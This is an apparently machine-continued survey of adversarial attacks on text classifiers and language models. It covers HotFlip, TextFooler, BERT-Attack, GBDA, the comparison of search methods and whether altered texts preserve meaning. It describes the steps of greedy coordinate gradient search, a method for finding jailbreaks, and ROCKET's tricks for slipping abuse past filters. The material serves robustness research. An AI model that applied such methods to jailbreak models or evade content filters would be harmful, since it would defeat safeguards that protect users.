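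They then added random noise during optimisation so that the embedding would still work when displaced. The optimisation succeeded even with noise ten times as large as the typical variation in the model's embedding table, but the attack still failed after rounding. Rounding every 300 steps and then continuing didn't help either, because the loss jumped each time and the jumps did not shrink. These tests used a single token, so they don't show that rounding must fail for longer sequences.

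### The four parts of an attack, and the size of the search

Most attacks on text therefore search among real texts. TextAttack, a software library that Morris and colleagues released in 2020, builds each attack from four parts. The goal defines what counts as success, usually any wrong label. The transformation proposes edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The constraints rule out unacceptable edits, such as those that change a word's part of speech. The search method determines which of the remaining texts the attacker tries, and in what order. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses these four parts to compare attacks.

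The transformation and the constraints together determine how many texts there are to search. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each has 10 permitted substitutes. The number of ways to change exactly three words is

$$\binom{20}{3} \times 10^3 = 1{,}140 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}140{,}000$$

If the attacker may change any number of words, there are 11²⁰ − 1 possible altered texts, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out that choosing the best combination of changes is a case of a problem that is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method always finds it.

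A greedy search makes the best single change, then the best next one, and so on, so it can miss pairs of changes that work only together. It would be guaranteed to do reasonably well if substitutions had diminishing returns, meaning that each one helped less when others were already in place. Liu and colleagues checked 300 texts and found only one where this held. In one film review, a substitution raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.9 millionths on its own, but by 4.8 millionths after another word had changed.

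### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose between real tokens, which avoids rounding. They represent a token as a list x with one entry per vocabulary item, where the entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing token a with token b lowers entry a by 1 and raises entry b by 1, so to first order the loss changes by

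$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

The model's input at that position is the sum of all the embeddings, each multiplied by its entry in x. The rate for entry b is therefore e_b · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the embedding, and the estimate becomes

$$L(e_b) - L(e_a) \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla L$$

This is the approximation behind the fast gradient sign method, with e_b − e_a as the perturbation. Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly used it to replace characters, and *OutFlip* (2021) gives the same formula for whole words. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every replacement at every position. For a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000, this covers about 600,000 replacements, each of which would otherwise need its own forward pass.

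The weakness of the estimate is that swapping a token is a jump, not a small step. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, u and v, and a classifier with two labels has the loss

$$L(u,v) = \frac{4u - u^2 + v}{10}$$

at one position in a favourable review. The current word is "funny", with the embedding (1, 2). The gradient there is (0.2, 0.1). For "amusing", at (4, 2), the difference is (3, 0) and the estimated rise in loss is 0.6. For "witty", at (2, 3), the difference is (1, 1) and the estimated rise is 0.3.

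| Word | Estimated loss | True loss | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% |
| amusing | 1.1 | 0.2 | 82% |
| witty | 0.8 | 0.7 | 49.7% |

An attacker who relies on the estimate picks "amusing", which makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, even though "witty" would have fooled it. The estimate is wrong because the −u² term curves the loss downwards, and the gradient at "funny" does not capture this curvature.

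Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search to change several tokens. After each change, they kept the ten most promising texts and computed new gradients for each, so they only had to approximate the effect of one replacement at a time. This worked well for characters. For words, they required each replacement to have a similar embedding to the original and the same part of speech. Under these constraints, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

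*TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later compared HotFlip with other attacks, allowing each to change up to a quarter of the words. The targets included BERT, a Google language model trained to predict hidden words from their context, and two of its successors. All three had been further trained to classify sentences from film reviews. HotFlip's success rate was 56% against BERT but only 23% and 18% against the successors. TextFooler, which uses no gradients, reached 83%, 69% and 70% against the same three models.

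### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack designed for an attacker who can see only the model's predictions and its confidence in them.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in confidence in the new label.
2. Rank the words by this score, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
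3. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 substitutes whose word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The vectors come from a table built specially for finding synonyms.
4. Discard substitutes with a different part of speech, and any that would make the whole sentence too dissimilar from the original according to a separate sentence-comparison model.
5. Try each remaining substitute on the target model. If any of them changes the label, keep the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and repeat from step 3 with the next word.

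For example, if deleting "funny" lowers the confidence in "favourable" from 0.9 to 0.6, the word scores 0.3. If the confidence falls to 0.3 instead, "unfavourable" rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and becomes the prediction, so the score is the 0.6 drop plus the 0.6 rise, or 1.2.

In TextAttack's terms, step 3 is the transformation, step 4 applies the constraints, and the other steps are the search. In the sentence with 20 words and 10 substitutes for each, ranking the words takes 20 queries and each changed word takes 10 more, so changing three words takes 50. An ordinary greedy search tests every substitute at every unchanged position before each change, which takes 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 queries. Testing every combination of three changes would take 1.14 million.

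TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews, averaging 215 words each, from 90.9% to 13.6%. On average, it changed 6.1% of the words in a review and used 1,134 queries. In one negative review from another collection, it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". Researchers dispute whether such changes preserve the meaning often enough.

The filter in step 4 limits the attack somewhat. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 11.5% with the sentence-similarity requirement and to 6.2% without it. The ranking mattered far more: when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 80.8% of news articles correctly, compared with 12.5% under the full attack.

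### Genetic search and substitutes from a language model

TextFooler never changes a word again once it has replaced it. A genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018 avoids this limitation by working on many altered texts at once. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, it starts with 60 copies of the original, each with one word replaced. In every round, it picks pairs of texts, favouring those that have lowered the model's confidence most, and combines each pair by taking each word from one text or the other. It then replaces one word in the result with the best available substitute. The best text so far is always kept for the next round, and the search stops after 20 rounds if no text has fooled the model.

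Combining two texts can join a useful change near the start of one with a useful change near the end of the other. Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues applied to text in 2020, is similar, but it also mixes each text with its own best version so far and with the best text in the group. Both methods need many queries because they maintain dozens of texts.

BERT-Attack, which Linyang Li and colleagues published in 2020, keeps a greedy search like TextFooler's but changes the transformation. It gives the original sentence to BERT and takes the words that BERT ranks highest at each position. One pass produces substitutes for the entire sentence, and they suit the context better than words from a synonym list might. Such a list could offer "shore" for "bank" in a sentence about loans. But words that suit the same context can also be opposites, such as "good" and "bad", so BERT-Attack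 leaves the original words visible to BERT instead of hiding them. Hou and colleagues report that this makes the substitutes more consistent with the original meaning.

Rare words are also difficult to replace because BERT splits them into several tokens. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out that an attack like this has to score combinations of candidate tokens to find a replacement for the whole word. Ten candidates for each of three tokens give 1,000 combinations.

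### Searching over probabilities instead of tokens

Guo and colleagues returned to gradient descent, but optimised a probability for every token at every position instead of a single text. Their attack, GBDA, stores a score Θᵢⱼ for each token j at each position i, and converts the scores at a position into probabilities πᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The model then receives a mixture of embeddings:

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\, e_j$$

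If a position has a 70% probability of "funny" and 30% of "witty", its input is 0.7 times the embedding of "funny" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "witty". This mixture changes smoothly with the scores, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them.

A mixture that fools the model is no guarantee that either word would. GBDA reduces this problem with the Gumbel-softmax, a formula that adds a random number gᵢⱼ to each score before computing the weights of the mixture:

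$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{e^{(\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T}}{\sum_k e^{(\Theta_{ik}+g_{ik})/T}}$$

When the temperature T is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and the random numbers determine which one, so the model receives inputs that resemble real tokens during optimisation. The attack also adds penalties to the loss for text to which a language model assigns low probability and for text whose meaning, as measured by another model, differs too much from the original's. It then draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities and checks each on the target model, since some will fail.

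GBDA initially favors the original text by giving each original token a score of 12 or 15 and every other token a score of 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 and a score of 12, the original token starts with a probability of about 84%. Because each position needs a score for every token in the vocabulary, a 40-token text requires 1.2 million scores, although a successful attack may change only a few tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this is excessive. GBDA also can't insert or delete tokens.

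GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%. Guo and colleagues then optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and tried the resulting texts on BERT. This transfer attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries, while BERT-Attack reduced it to 10.6% with 213. The transfer attack needed only BERT's predicted label, not its confidence.

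GBDA's advantage was less consistent when Hou and colleagues limited every attack to changing a quarter of the words. It succeeded more often than BERT-Attack on news articles (70% against 62%). On film-review sentences, it succeeded slightly less often and took 11.4 seconds per text, compared with 1.7 for BERT-Attack. GBDA also takes a lot of computation to tune. *SPARTA* (2025), which still used GBDA as its white-box comparison, reports that finding good settings took about 31 hours on 24 A100 graphics processors.

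Hou and colleagues' attack, TextGrad, avoids mixtures. For each position in the text, it stores the probability of making a change and the probability of choosing each substitute. A language model proposes the substitutes, as in BERT-Attack. At every step, TextGrad draws 20 real texts from these probabilities and updates the probabilities using the average of the texts' gradients. On five tasks, its success rate against BERT was 2.5 to 14 percentage points higher than that of a greedy search with the same substitutes. Some of this gain comes from restarting the attack at several random points.

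### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient search in 2023 as a way to find jailbreaks. The attacker wants a particular reply, so the search is meant to lower the loss on that reply instead of raising the loss on a correct label. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as an extension of HotFlip. Each round of the search has three steps.

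1. Compute HotFlip's estimate for every possible token at each position the attacker controls, and keep a shortlist for each position.
2. Create a batch of texts, each with one token replaced by another from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on the whole batch to obtain the true losses, and keep the text with the lowest.

The third step corrects errors like the one in the example with "amusing" and "witty". A misleading estimate can put a bad token on the shortlist, but the exact test will reject it. The method can still miss a good token if the estimate ranks it too low for the shortlist. Biswas and colleagues used shortlists of 256 tokens and batches of 512 texts, so replacing a single token took 512 forward passes. The search can normally use tokens with any meaning, because the attacker adds them to a request and leaves the request itself unchanged.

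### Comparing search methods on equal terms

A new attack often changes both the search method and the permitted edits, so a higher success rate doesn't show which change helped. For example, Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, but the two attacks used different filters. Yoo and colleagues separated the two effects by running each search method on the same sets of permitted edits. The table shows the attack success rate against BERT on Yelp reviews, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

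| Search method | Close neighbours in word vectors | Words that share units of meaning in the HowNet database |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy over all positions | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) |
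| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Changing the permitted edits raised every method's success rate by at least 42 percentage points, while the best and worst methods in either column differ by at most 25 points. Differences in success rate between whole attacks can therefore come mostly from how strict their constraints were.

Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and permitted edits, the genetic algorithm did better than beam search in only one and used more queries in 11. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking words by importance when texts are long or time is limited, and using beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

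Random order worked better for Yoo and colleagues than for Jin and colleagues, who found that choosing words at random made TextFooler much less effective. Jin and colleagues kept the share of changed words fixed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text. A random order can often succeed eventually, but more of the words it changes hardly matter.

Liu and colleagues proposed a local search that can undo earlier decisions. At each step it considers replacing another word, restoring an original word or swapping one substitute for another, and makes whichever change helps most. They tested it in 26 settings from five earlier attacks, keeping each attack's own substitutes, and it had the higher success rate in 25. It needed between 1.2 and 23 times fewer queries than the genetic and particle swarm methods, but more queries than the greedy methods. They also proved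 that it reaches at least a third of the best possible score when substitutions have diminishing returns, and proved a weaker guarantee for other cases. Their own test suggests that the diminishing-returns condition almost never holds.

### When simple rules are enough

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, first tried a more sophisticated method for text, which estimated a gradient from the model's answers to nearby tokens, moved the embedding in that direction and rounded to the nearest token. Under the strict constraints from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, it was about as successful as existing methods. They then tried much simpler rules, such as picking a permitted substitute at random or always the one farthest from the original word. The table gives their results for BERT on film reviews. Without constraints, the attacks could use any of a word's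 50 nearest neighbours.

| Method | Success with constraints | Success without constraints | Queries without constraints | Words changed without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 21.8% | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Random substitute, one pass | 11.5% | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Farthest substitute, one pass | 12.3% | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
| Random substitutes, repeated passes | 17.3% | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |

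With constraints, there were few substitutions to search. The constraints required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words, and the average word in the vector table had only 0.72 neighbours that close. A 20-word sentence of average words would have about 14 permitted substitutes before the checks on part of speech and sentence similarity removed any, so an attacker could try them all. Berger and colleagues concluded that the benchmark's constraints were too strict, and its models too easy to fool, for meaningful research on search methods.

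Without constraints, random choice succeeded almost as often as beam search and used far fewer queries, but it changed about four times as many words. Unlike beam search, it could also change the same word repeatedly. Success rate alone therefore makes the simple rules look better than they are, because each additional change could alter the meaning.

The choice of search method also mattered more when the constraints allowed more substitutions. With TextFooler's own substitutions, which require a similarity of only 0.7, Liu and colleagues' local search succeeded against BERT on 92.9% of short film reviews, compared with 78.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, but it used 614 queries per review instead of 128.

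## Whether an altered text still means the same

The success rate of a text attack depends on which altered texts count as valid. Some researchers require the text to keep its meaning. Others require only that the correct label stays the same, that readers suspect nothing, or that the text still does what a real attacker needs.

### What a real attacker needs

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that anyone who studies attacks for security reasons should start from a plausible attacker. They described five sets of rules, which the table lists from strictest to loosest.

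| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | A photograph with tiny changes to its pixels |
| Content-preserving | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | Any input that seems real to a person | A voicemail that makes a voice assistant unlock a door |
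| Content-constrained | Any input that carries a certain payload | Any message that advertises a spammer's product |
| Unconstrained | Anything at all | Strange noise that unlocks the door when nobody is home |

An attacker doesn't always need to hide a change. For example, people who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped, so the pirate has no reason to hide the cropping from them. Text attacks rarely meet the rule that an altered input must be indistinguishable from the original, because readers can tell almost any two different texts apart unless the changed characters look identical on screen.

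*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) applied similar reasoning to spam, abuse and false news. Someone who posts abuse has to get past a filter and still insult the reader, but doesn't have to disguise the edits. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked small changes and good grammar below fooling the filter, keeping the harmful message and using few queries.

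Their own attack, ROCKET, uses crude tricks such as putting a space inside a word or adding a few harmless words at the end. On a collection of abusive tweets, it fooled BERT 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, while BERT-Attack succeeded 56.8% of the time with an average of 139. Annotators scored how well the altered texts kept their abusive meaning, on a scale up to 2. ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. In one message, a synonym attack changed "toaster" to "wassailer". On two collections of spam, however, no attack, including ROCKET, succeeded more than 6.5% of the time.

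### When meaning and label come apart

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible requirements for an altered text into four constraints, which cover its meaning, its grammar, the number of characters changed, and whether it would make a reader suspicious. The paper illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates the one on grammar. Respelling several words with digits and extra letters changes too many characters. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but may make a reader suspicious, because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

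A change to a text can keep its meaning but change its correct label. Suppose a classifier decides whether a passage is in modern or Shakespearean English. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

The meaning of a text can change while its correct label stays the same. If "The film is funny" becomes "The film is moving", the sentence means something different but is still favourable, so a classifier that labels it "unfavourable" is wrong. Researchers often require an altered text to keep its original meaning anyway, as an indirect way to make sure that the label stays correct.

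### How software checks meaning and grammar

An attack may consider thousands of candidate texts, too many for people to judge, so it relies on automatic checks. One check compares the vectors of the old and new words, and another compares vectors for the whole sentence or the part around the change. The second kind of vector comes from a sentence encoder, a network that turns a piece of text into a single list of numbers. A candidate passes either check if the cosine similarity between the two vectors exceeds a chosen threshold. Some attacks also run a grammar checker.

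Antonyms can pass the sentence check because encoders give them similar vectors. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) explain that common encoders learn largely by predicting words or sentences from their context, and "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty".

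Shared words raise the score further. Suppose, for simplicity, that a sentence vector is the sum of 20 word vectors, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another. If an attacker replaces one word vector with its exact opposite, 19 terms still match and one counts against the match, so the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{19-1}{20} = 0.90$$

With 100 words, it would be 0.98. TextFooler reduces this problem by comparing only the 15 words around a change, but the same calculation still gives 0.87.

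Real encoders are more complicated than a sum, but they behave similarly. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) replaced up to ten words in news articles, at positions that TextFooler had already selected for change. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even replacing the words with random common ones left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower.

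Word vectors can be better at ruling out antonyms. TextFooler and the genetic attack use vectors adjusted to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Chiang and Lee measured how well these vectors separate suitable synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms but only 0.63 for synonyms that fit a different sense of the original word. For example, "urge" can replace "recommend" in "I recommend that you leave", but not in "I highly recommend it".

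Such mistakes are common in PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from the dictionary database WordNet. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 of its replacements and found that only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in another sense. They used software to identify the sense of each original word, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Substitutes from BERT present a different problem, because few of them are synonyms of the original word. When Chiang and Lee hid a word and took BERT's 30 most likely replacements, the list contained an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. Leaving the word visible raised these averages to 0.14 and 0.09. Nearly all the other candidates were neither synonyms nor antonyms of the original word in WordNet. Some of them might still suit the sentence, but Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge them.

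A grammar checker can't detect that a word has been replaced with its antonym, because "The film is bad" is as grammatical as "The film is good". It also misses many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news articles in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per article to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per article.

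These weaknesses matter more in an attack than in a random sample of edits, because the search looks for texts that change the classifier's prediction. Replacing "good" with "bad" should change the prediction of any competent classifier, so if the checks let antonyms through, the search will tend to find them. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the checks themselves by looking for antonyms that keep an encoder's similarity score as high as possible.

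### What Morris and colleagues found

Morris and colleagues tested whether texts altered by TextFooler and by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues kept their meaning. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and showed each one next to its original to ten crowdworkers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Morris and colleagues set the threshold for preserved meaning at an average of 4, or "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

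Earlier researchers often asked people how similar the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues advise against this because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ.

The altered texts also often had more errors than the originals. The grammar checker LanguageTool found this in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. People rarely make some of these errors, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Workers who saw a mixture of real and altered sentences from film reviews identified 69.2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

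Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that matched human judgment. They asked people about pairs of words with different similarity scores, and about pairs of texts. People generally agreed that the meaning was the same when similarity was at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. The researchers added these thresholds and a grammar check to TextFooler, kept its search procedure, and attacked BERT again.

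| Texts | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

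The original attack, TextFooler, failed to preserve the meaning of a review that praised "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". It changed "powerful" to "pompous" and "intrigue" to "plots", which switched BERT's classification from favourable to unfavourable. Many readers would also consider the altered review unfavourable. The strict version of the attack made a valid substitution in a review containing "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Changing only "film" to "films" made BERT classify the review as favourable, though the reviewer still advises against watching.

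The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Without it, the strict attack succeeded on 52.9% to 87.1% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing the limit on sentence similarity gave success rates of 22.9% to 45.0%, and removing the grammar check raised success by less than two percentage points. Berger and colleagues later found that the word limit leaves the attack very few substitutes to try, so some of the fall in success may come from excluding valid substitutes as well as invalid ones.

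Morris and colleagues also compared the two attacks' search methods under the same constraints. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's greedy search, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the original constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from looser constraints.

The quality of the altered reviews also had some effect on training. Adding TextFooler's 7,382 altered reviews to BERT's training data slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding 825 from the strict attack slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT noticeably harder to fool. TextFooler's reviews may have lowered accuracy because some of them no longer matched their labels.

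### Nine attacks judged by 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, extended the human tests to nine attacks and 378 participants. Participants read reviews of up to 50 words and judged whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. They also rated how well altered reviews preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The table shows six of the attacks. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack, and BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, take their substitutes from a language model.

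| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% | Not applicable |

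Participants disagreed with the original label for 28.14% of the altered reviews and 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. With BAE and CLARE, participants agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance. This would be expected if language models often suggest words that fit the sentence but reverse its meaning. TextFooler and FGA use word vectors that separate antonyms, which may explain why the reviews they altered kept the correct label more often, though the attacks differ in other ways too.

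Whether TextFooler's attacks are valid also depends on the standard. Readers gave its altered reviews the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered reviews, but rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. Most of its short reviews therefore qualify if a valid attack only has to keep the correct answer, but many don't if it has to preserve the meaning. Readers also suspected that well over half of them had been altered.

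Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers gave the original label, although more changes did make readers more suspicious. A limit on the number of edits is therefore a poor substitute for checking meaning. For each attack, the researchers chose reviews evenly across the range of changes, up to 40% of the words for most attacks, so heavily edited texts may be more common in the study than in ordinary use of these attacks. Participants saw new errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while the grammar checker LanguageTool reported any errors in only 17.7%.

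### An encoder that separates good from bad

Stricter thresholds reject good substitutes along with bad ones, so Herel and colleagues tried to improve the similarity measure instead. They trained seven simple classifiers on labelled data for tasks such as identifying sentiment, identifying emotions and judging whether one sentence implies another. Their encoder averages the vectors that the seven classifiers produce for a sentence. Because sentiment classifiers are trained to separate "good" from "bad", the encoder gave the two film sentences a similarity of 0.63, well below the threshold of 0.95.

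Herel and colleagues then ran TextFooler with each encoder, and five annotators judged up to 100 successful attacks in each setting. The table gives the success rate before and after removing texts that the annotators judged to have a different meaning.

| Texts | Universal Sentence Encoder | After human check | New encoder | After human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
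| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Short film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

With the new encoder, Herel and colleagues found fewer attacks in total but more that people accepted. When they combined it with the strict limits of Morris and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 11.8% of short film reviews after the human check, compared with 61.4% under TextFooler's looser limits. The strict limits therefore removed many attacks that these annotators considered valid, so the low success rates in Morris and colleagues' study probably understate how often a valid attack exists.

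The size of the difference is less certain, because Herel and colleagues used a more lenient test. Annotators judged whether two texts had a "similar meaning", and an average of 2.5 on a four-point scale was enough to pass. Morris and colleagues had warned against asking a question close to this one. The new encoder also seems to measure shared labels as much as shared meaning. It gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so tasty" a similarity of 0.95, although the two sentences share only their approval. The encoder improved the results most on Yelp reviews, and one of its seven classifiers was trained on such reviews.

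### Single-word changes to mathematics problems

Most of these studies attacked small classifiers from before 2021. Newer language models write out an answer instead of choosing a label, which makes mathematics problems a convenient test. Each problem has one numerical answer, and *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out that the correct answer is therefore unambiguous after a change that preserves the meaning.

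*MSCR* (2025) reports large drops in accuracy after changes to a single word. Its attack collects substitutes from three sources: the target model's own embeddings, WordNet, and BERT's predictions for the word when it is hidden. It tries them one at a time until the target model gives a different answer from the correct one. A second language model then checks that the new answer is wrong. The tests used school-level word problems from GSM8K and harder problems from MATH500. The researchers attacked twelve open models directly, then tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o on the questions altered to fool Gemma 3 27B.

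| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH500, before | MATH500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 85.90% | 36.01% | 76.20% | 49.80% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.86% | 65.43% | 57.60% | 45.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 94.39% | 75.59% | 93.00% | 79.20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.10% | 77.79% | 92.00% | 75.00% |
| o3 (transferred questions) | 97.41% | 81.53% | 98.20% | 91.40% |
| GPT-4o (transferred questions) | 96.28% | 79.07% | 76.00% | 68.20% |

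The smallest Qwen model had the largest drop on GSM8K, 49.89 percentage points. Gemma's answers to the altered GSM8K questions were on average almost twice as long as its answers to the originals.

Whether these drops show a weakness depends on whether the edits preserve the problem's meaning. Most of the published examples are harmless, such as replacing "Josh" with "he" at the start of a question, or writing "carla" without a capital letter. But one example changes the problem. In the original, Josh buys a house for 80,000 dollars and spends 50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%. The house is then worth 200,000 dollars, and his profit is 70,000. The attack changed "by 150%" to "to 150%". If that means 150% of the purchase price, the house is worth 120,000 dollars and Josh loses 10,000. If it means 150% of everything he spent, he gains 65,000. Gemma gave this second answer,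 which counted as a successful attack.

In another example, the attack changed "the greatest integer less than" to "less Ethan". A reader could probably guess the intended question, but the edit doesn't preserve the original meaning in any ordinary sense. *MSCR* reports no human check of its edits, so the share of invalid edits is unknown.

The search itself may also make the models look more fragile than they are. The models ran with a setting that makes their answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the attack stops at the first wrong answer. Suppose a model gets a certain problem wrong once in a thousand attempts, and the attack tries 200 harmless edits that have no effect on it. The chance of at least one wrong answer is

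$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

A fair comparison would ask the original question as many times as the attack asks altered versions, but *MSCR* doesn't report such a control.

The search chose the edits to fool Gemma, so chance can't explain why o3 and GPT-4o also did worse. o3 missed fewer than 3% of the GSM8K questions before the attack and more than 18% after it. Either the models share a real weakness or many of the edits changed the problem. If an edit changes the correct answer, a model that solves the new problem correctly won't match the old answer. People would have to check the altered questions to settle this.

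Ordinary changes do much less damage. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which varies details such as the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points. This suggests that harmful edits are uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out, because nobody chose these changes to fool the model. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

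### Rewrites by language models

Language models can also write the altered texts. A model that rewrites a whole sentence doesn't need a list of synonyms and seldom makes the grammatical errors that reveal word substitutions. Morris and colleagues treat paraphrases as meaning-preserving by definition, but Herel and colleagues note that automatic paraphrasing often changes a sentence's meaning. A fluent rewrite can be harder to check than a clumsy substitution, because a reader may not notice that the rewrite has dropped a condition.

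A strong model can help check whether an altered mathematics problem still means the same. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each original question, a paraphrase, and a version with altered numbers. As intended, Gemini's answers stayed the same for the paraphrases and changed for the versions with altered numbers. A check like this could flag the change from "by 150%" to "to 150%". But a different answer to a paraphrase could mean either that the paraphrase changed the problem or that Gemini made a mistake, and Gemini answered each version only once.

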